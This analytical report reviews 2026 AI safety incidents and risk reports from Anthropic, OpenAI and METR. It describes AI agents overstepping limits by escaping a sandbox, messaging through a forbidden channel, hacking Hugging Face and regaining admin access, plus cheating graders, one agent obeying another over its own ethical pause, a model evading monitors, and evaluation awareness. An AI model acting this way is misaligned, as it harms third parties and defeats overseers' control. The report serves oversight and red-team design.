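METR reviewed this work twice. In March, METR (2026) examined a standalone report almost identical to the sabotage chapter and disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a slightly later version, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the February chapter on automated research, which used the same staff survey. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately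 supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

### The August report on misalignment

Anthropic raised its rating of this risk twice between February and August 2026. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, examined abilities such as keeping secrets and acting carefully and decisively, and rated the risk from that model "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the rating was "low", and The Next Web notes that most news coverage led with this change.

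The August chapter, newly titled "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that their known misalignment has a low expected harm. It considers it very unlikely that the models have severe unknown misalignment that is pervasive, meaning present across most situations, and it argues that unknown misalignment limited to particular contexts has a low expected harm. It also claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment. The remaining two claims are that the threat modelling is sufficient and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment.

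Anthropic makes only a modest claim about its safeguards against pervasive misalignment. It relies on such misalignment being absent, because it is much less sure that its safeguards could contain it. Its evidence for this absence comes from its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models, the training of its current models, and the alignment assessment. It considers none of these arguments conclusive.

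Evaluation awareness can weaken this combination considerably. As an invented example, suppose the other evidence implies a 20% chance of pervasive misalignment. If the assessment would expose 80% of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 5%. If it would expose only 30% of misaligned models because models often recognise tests, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 15%.

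Anthropic lists this among the chapter's limitations. It also concedes that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company also admits models may understand how it monitors them better than its researchers think.

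Mowshowitz highlights several failures covered in the same report. In one, Anthropic's training exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. A model that learns to write reasoning that graders like may give monitors a less honest picture of what it is doing. In another, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring.

### Four break-ins and what they say about motive

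Anthropic published more evidence about behaviour over the summer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given the models one.

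One of these cases happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic rated in February. Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. But the missed case weakens the argument that a bad tendency would have produced visible warning signs, because this sign went unnoticed for seven months.

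The incidents fit Anthropic's view that its models misbehave mostly to finish a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But in February, Anthropic had thought that failures from overeagerness were unlikely to contribute to any of its eight pathways. The break-ins show that a model can attack a real organisation without any secret long-term plan, though they were not sabotage of Anthropic and don't refute its February assessment.

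A congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar quotes Anthropic's account of a case in which Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The model's belief that it was in a test made it more dangerous, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. The letter also notes that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

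### METR's review of October 2026

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August chapter in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

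METR's reviewers called the chapter "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. They also had access to the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers would therefore tend to overestimate one of the main safeguards.

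Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change METR's conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate reply. Five days before the review came out, it announced that METR staff would get much wider access to the company, which should allow future reviewers to check Anthropic's claims for themselves.

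### When limited ability is the main protection

A finding of low risk that depends on a model's limited ability can go out of date as models become more capable, even if their motives don't change. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has a 10% chance of attempting serious sabotage and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the next model is just as likely to try but has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk rises to 5%.

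Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR found Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR thinks much of the acceleration comes from AI's help with the research. It cautions that the finding may apply only to well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than messy ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

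Safety assessments go out of date sooner when AI progress speeds up. In February, Anthropic wrote that an improvement in reasoning equal to three months of early-2025 progress could call its alignment audit into question. If progress is now twice as fast, an improvement of that size takes about six weeks. The August report covered the period to 15 July, and METR published its review 14 weeks after that date, which at the doubled pace is enough time for two such improvements.

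METR reached a similar conclusion about the danger of AI speeding up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two dangers are connected because people check less of the research as models do more of it, and staff involvement was one of the protections against sandbagging in February.

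Anthropic's safety policy accounts for part of this problem. While the risk is only just plausible, the policy allows an argument for safety to rely heavily on the models' limited ability. As the risk gets harder to rule out, the argument should draw on restricted access, monitoring, and evidence that models don't tend to deceive or sabotage. Jurkovic and colleagues' review suggests that in July these were not yet strong enough to replace limited ability as the main reason for confidence.

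Before a more capable model starts work inside Anthropic, a red team could test whether the company's monitors and staff can stop sabotage. The red team could instruct the model to sabotage a mock research project, and require monitors and staff together to stop at least 19 of 20 attempts before those attempts did lasting damage. If they stopped fewer, Anthropic could keep the model away from safety research and training data until its safeguards improved.

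## OpenAI in summer 2026, the Hugging Face breach and the Astra model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's monitors and staff did not stop them in time. Less than a month later, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra, a model it planned to release, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

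| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents' activity during a cyber test, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
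| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own models and discloses it |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its models |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes its paused training and new safeguards |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports on the breach |
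| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares that Astra is at Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

### How a test reached another company

OpenAI's technical report on the breach traces it to a routine test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, and the research model did most of the damage. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but all of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

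The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. They used login credentials they found exposed online, along with more previously unknown flaws, to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copy four private code repositories. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the forbidden message channel between 7 and 13 July.

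OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the hidden string they needed, but they believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so attacking another company did not improve their scores.

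This case is hard to fit into a threat model that weighs an attacker's gain against the risks. The real gain was zero, so an analyst who knew how the grader worked might have concluded that the agents had no reason to attack. But the agents acted on what they believed about the grader, and they didn't have to fear arrest.

Some agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical. One agent realised that attacking a real company was probably unauthorised and paused, but went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. An agent that behaves well when working alone may therefore stop doing so once it starts taking instructions from others.

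### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. After the security alert on 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity to agents using the package service to send messages and move through the network. The staff decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, took it offline and closed the known holes. But the leaders in charge of the response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again a day later.

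OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the break-in to its models on 20 July, after another internal alert. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

### What the threat model had left out

The largest gap was in monitoring. OpenAI said in its 18 August statement that it had focused its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced training runs. It ranked these as the most dangerous workloads because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. The monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools, nor did it cover the tests that led to the breach. The ranking made sense if each workload had only the access OpenAI had given it, but the agents in the tests obtained more.

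OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but the company expanded those monitors after the breach, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps little if the people who receive it let the test continue, as happened in June.

OpenAI had also underestimated the risk of the test environment, where its agents were most dangerous and the company had not been watching them. Evaluators had switched off the models' usual safeguards, so only the sandbox and monitoring could protect the public. The Preparedness Framework required protections against a misaligned model rated High in cybersecurity, but only for "large-scale internal deployment", which doesn't clearly include tests. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the instructions and software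 it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

The breach also combined a cyber danger with a loss-of-control danger. OpenAI had anticipated this combination in its framework but set no threshold for long-range autonomy. In July, the agents' hacking skill let them escape containment, and their persistence on impossible tasks gave them a reason to use that skill. Containment and monitoring, two of the controls Meta uses to define loss of control, failed in the same week. OpenAI regained control, but it calls the breach a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents are now possible.

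Finally, OpenAI had designed the test for agents working separately. As an invented example, suppose a break-in requires five discoveries and an agent has a 5% chance of making each one. A single agent would succeed about once in 3 million attempts. If 1,200 agents worked separately, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 1 in 2,700. If the 1,200 agents shared every discovery, they would almost certainly succeed. An evaluator who measures agents one at a time could therefore greatly underestimate what they can do as a group.

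In its technical report, OpenAI similarly advises other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or that human limits on attention and coordination will slow an attacker down. OpenAI also expects criminals and other attackers to copy the method deliberately, which would turn a laboratory accident into an ordinary misuse threat.

### Similar breaches in other companies' tests

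OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three of the four break-ins by Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names Mythos 5 and an internal research model among those involved, and attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic found the fourth case, from January, only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

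On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cyber tests. Anthropic says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards.

These incidents call for different remedies. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, so stronger isolation might have stopped them. In Anthropic's cases the barrier was missing by mistake, and checking the connection before the test could have revealed this. Isolation could not have protected the public in the UK test, because the model needed the internet to do the work. The testers had to rely on the model to stay within its instructions, or on someone to interrupt it quickly when it didn't.

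### The High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It can do this by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. OpenAI must then meet its High standard of security, protect against misuse before external release, and protect against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI also promises to help improve cyberdefence.

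A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working attacks for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI worries that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by attacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

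Words such as "many", "hardened" and "novel" leave much to judgement. The technical report describes the July breach as a successful attack on "hardened production environments", which sounds close to the second route to Critical, and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical. One possible reason is that the threshold describes what a single model can do, whereas the breach involved many agents pooling their discoveries. If so, the threshold needs a clearer rule for groups of agents, because an attacker who can run one copy of a model can usually run hundreds.

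### The evidence on Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It cited internal tests and expert assessments but published few details. Ali (2026) objected in *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private* that key test results remained private.

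OpenAI released more test results in September, first in *Path to Astra* (2026) and then in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's highest score was 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. But OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different old flaw that it recalled.

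OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time. Some of the drop may come from different scoring, since the public test gives full marks for a flaw if any one of five attempts works. But during the newer test Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorised because nobody had reported them.

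The expert tests were closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and let it use up to 64 subagents. They supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, though the specialists found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate task, it found and exploited a flaw in less than 12 hours that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

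Outside testers found less evidence for the rating. The firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have argued that Astra was still below Critical because a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. But its decision to use the higher rating seems right, given how fast the model broke into both. Waiting for successful attacks on ten more products would mostly have produced more of the same evidence.

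OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, but its technical report describes a separate incident on 19 July. Another internal model from Astra's family used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. That model's later training differed from Astra's, and later training shapes much of a model's behaviour, so the incident is better evidence of the family's abilities than of how Astra would behave.

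### The promised halt and the actual pause

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's response to Astra was more selective, but it began before the company had decided that the model was Critical.

For two weeks after the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused AI development over safety concerns. From 7 August, OpenAI also paused work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer. Other training and testing continued under stricter controls.

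eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that this was far from a freeze. Product work, most deployment and most research continued, and the pause applied to a particular group of high-risk training and testing.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the word "specified". The text requires only that the company first specify the protections, though a strict reader might expect all work on a Critical model to stop until they were working. OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it declared Astra Critical, by which time it considered its new requirements to be in place. If specifying the protections was enough, OpenAI had met the condition for ending the promised halt before the halt formally began.

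OpenAI deserves some credit for acting when it could not rule out Critical, since the halt clause doesn't require that. But the framework has a weakness: it described the High standard in advance and left the Critical one to be written later. OpenAI wrote the Critical requirements while the lack of them was holding up its most valuable new model, so outsiders could not compare its decision with a standard it had set before it was under that pressure.

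### Turning the lessons into goals

OpenAI's statement of 18 August contains several requirements specific enough for a red team to test. The tests in the last column are suggestions.

| Failure in the breach | New requirement | A test for a red team |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service gave agents a way out | Taking over one workload or supporting service must not by itself open the internet or other internal networks | Start with full control of one workload and try to get out |
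| Monitors did not cover the cyber tests | Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools | Start a run in an unusual part of the system and see whether monitors notice it |
| OpenAI was slow to recognise what its agents were doing | Aim to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces a concern | Stage bad behaviour at random hours and time the alerts |
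| Staff let a suspicious test continue | For the most serious alerts, pause the activity unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Stage an ambiguous incident and see whether staff pause the run |

The pause rule is probably the most valuable of these, because it changes what happens when people are unsure. On 27 June, staff knew the suspicious activity was real, and they let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it if the monitoring system had given the alert its highest priority. The pause would have come two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. But a pause protects people only until someone restarts the test, as OpenAI did on 7 July. The company now plans clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

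Agents could still do a fair amount of damage within these time limits. The first 30 minutes begin when the monitoring system flags a concern, which may be some time after the behaviour starts, and staff then have another 30 minutes to investigate. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At that pace, agents would take nearly 300 actions in an hour. OpenAI is working towards systems that can shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

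The monitors also have to detect misbehaviour in the activity they cover. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks when testers told it to. A red team would therefore learn more by using Astra as the attacker than by replaying July's incidents with an older model.

For the isolation goal, a red team should try attacks that begin with more than one failure. The agents in July combined several flaws, so a system that can survive any single failure might not have contained them. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench tests individual barriers, using 22 targets inspired by software the company uses internally. Astra broke through 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. OpenAI stresses that its security doesn't depend on any of these programs alone.

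OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. This may help explain why the company had monitored only the runs it ranked most dangerous. The company will also be tempted to narrow its monitoring rule once the memory of the breach fades, so it would be useful for it to publish the share of runs it monitors.

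OpenAI also based a test of the models' behaviour on the breach. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting but forbidden targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, since the test recreates the motive as well as the opportunity. But OpenAI acknowledges that this does not show Astra would behave reliably elsewhere, partly because models can recognise tests. Testing a new kind of temptation would be a better check than repeating this test.

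### The conditions for releasing Astra

OpenAI's threat model for the release has two pathways. A malicious user could use Astra to attack well-defended systems, or Astra could cause harm by taking actions nobody authorised. The company applies the second pathway to its internal work as well as to customers.

For misuse, OpenAI considers three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a major intrusion into international finance with losses of many billions of dollars. It asks whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort needed for each. Losses in the financial scenario could fall well short of the "hundreds of billions" that the Preparedness Framework requires for severe harm. They are closer to the $1 billion floor in OpenAI's legal framework, which seems a more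 sensible point to start preparing.

OpenAI uses refusal training as one layer of protection for Astra. On a set of prompts designed to trick earlier models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had ten such prompts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, checks on suspicious accounts and a monitor that can stop an agent mid-task. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated attackers did find some jailbreaks that elicited help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

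The company also released Astra's abilities in stages. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI planned to extend access to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to check which flaws are serious, but the difference makes a trusted account very valuable to a criminal. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security, and its threat model includes stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their permitted work.

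A red team could use the same 92% figure to set a goal of obtaining Daybreak access with false documents or a stolen login, on the budget of a criminal gang. If it succeeded for less than the cost of finding a good jailbreak, OpenAI would know to spend its next dollar on checking identities.

### Who judges the threshold

OpenAI itself decides whether a model is at Critical and whether the safeguards are good enough. The delays and extra costs of a Critical rating gave it reasons to rate Astra lower, but it chose Critical. A conflict of interest is more worrying in the decision to release. OpenAI declared the model Critical on 1 September, having concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, and released it two days later. It has not published the full internal report behind that conclusion, partly because the report could help attackers. Two days was also too short for outsiders to test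 the conclusion before the release.

OpenAI had promised on 7 August to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra's abilities. By the release, Irregular had tested the model's hacking abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute had examined how well people could monitor its reasoning. But the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, the setting in which the July breach happened.

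The outside investigation of the breach also had limits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it did not include the first warnings in May or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account for those periods. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

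More outside testing will also create more places from which a model could escape. OpenAI has promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls for their riskiest work. Anthropic's incidents show why partners need them, since the misconfiguration was in a third party's test environment.
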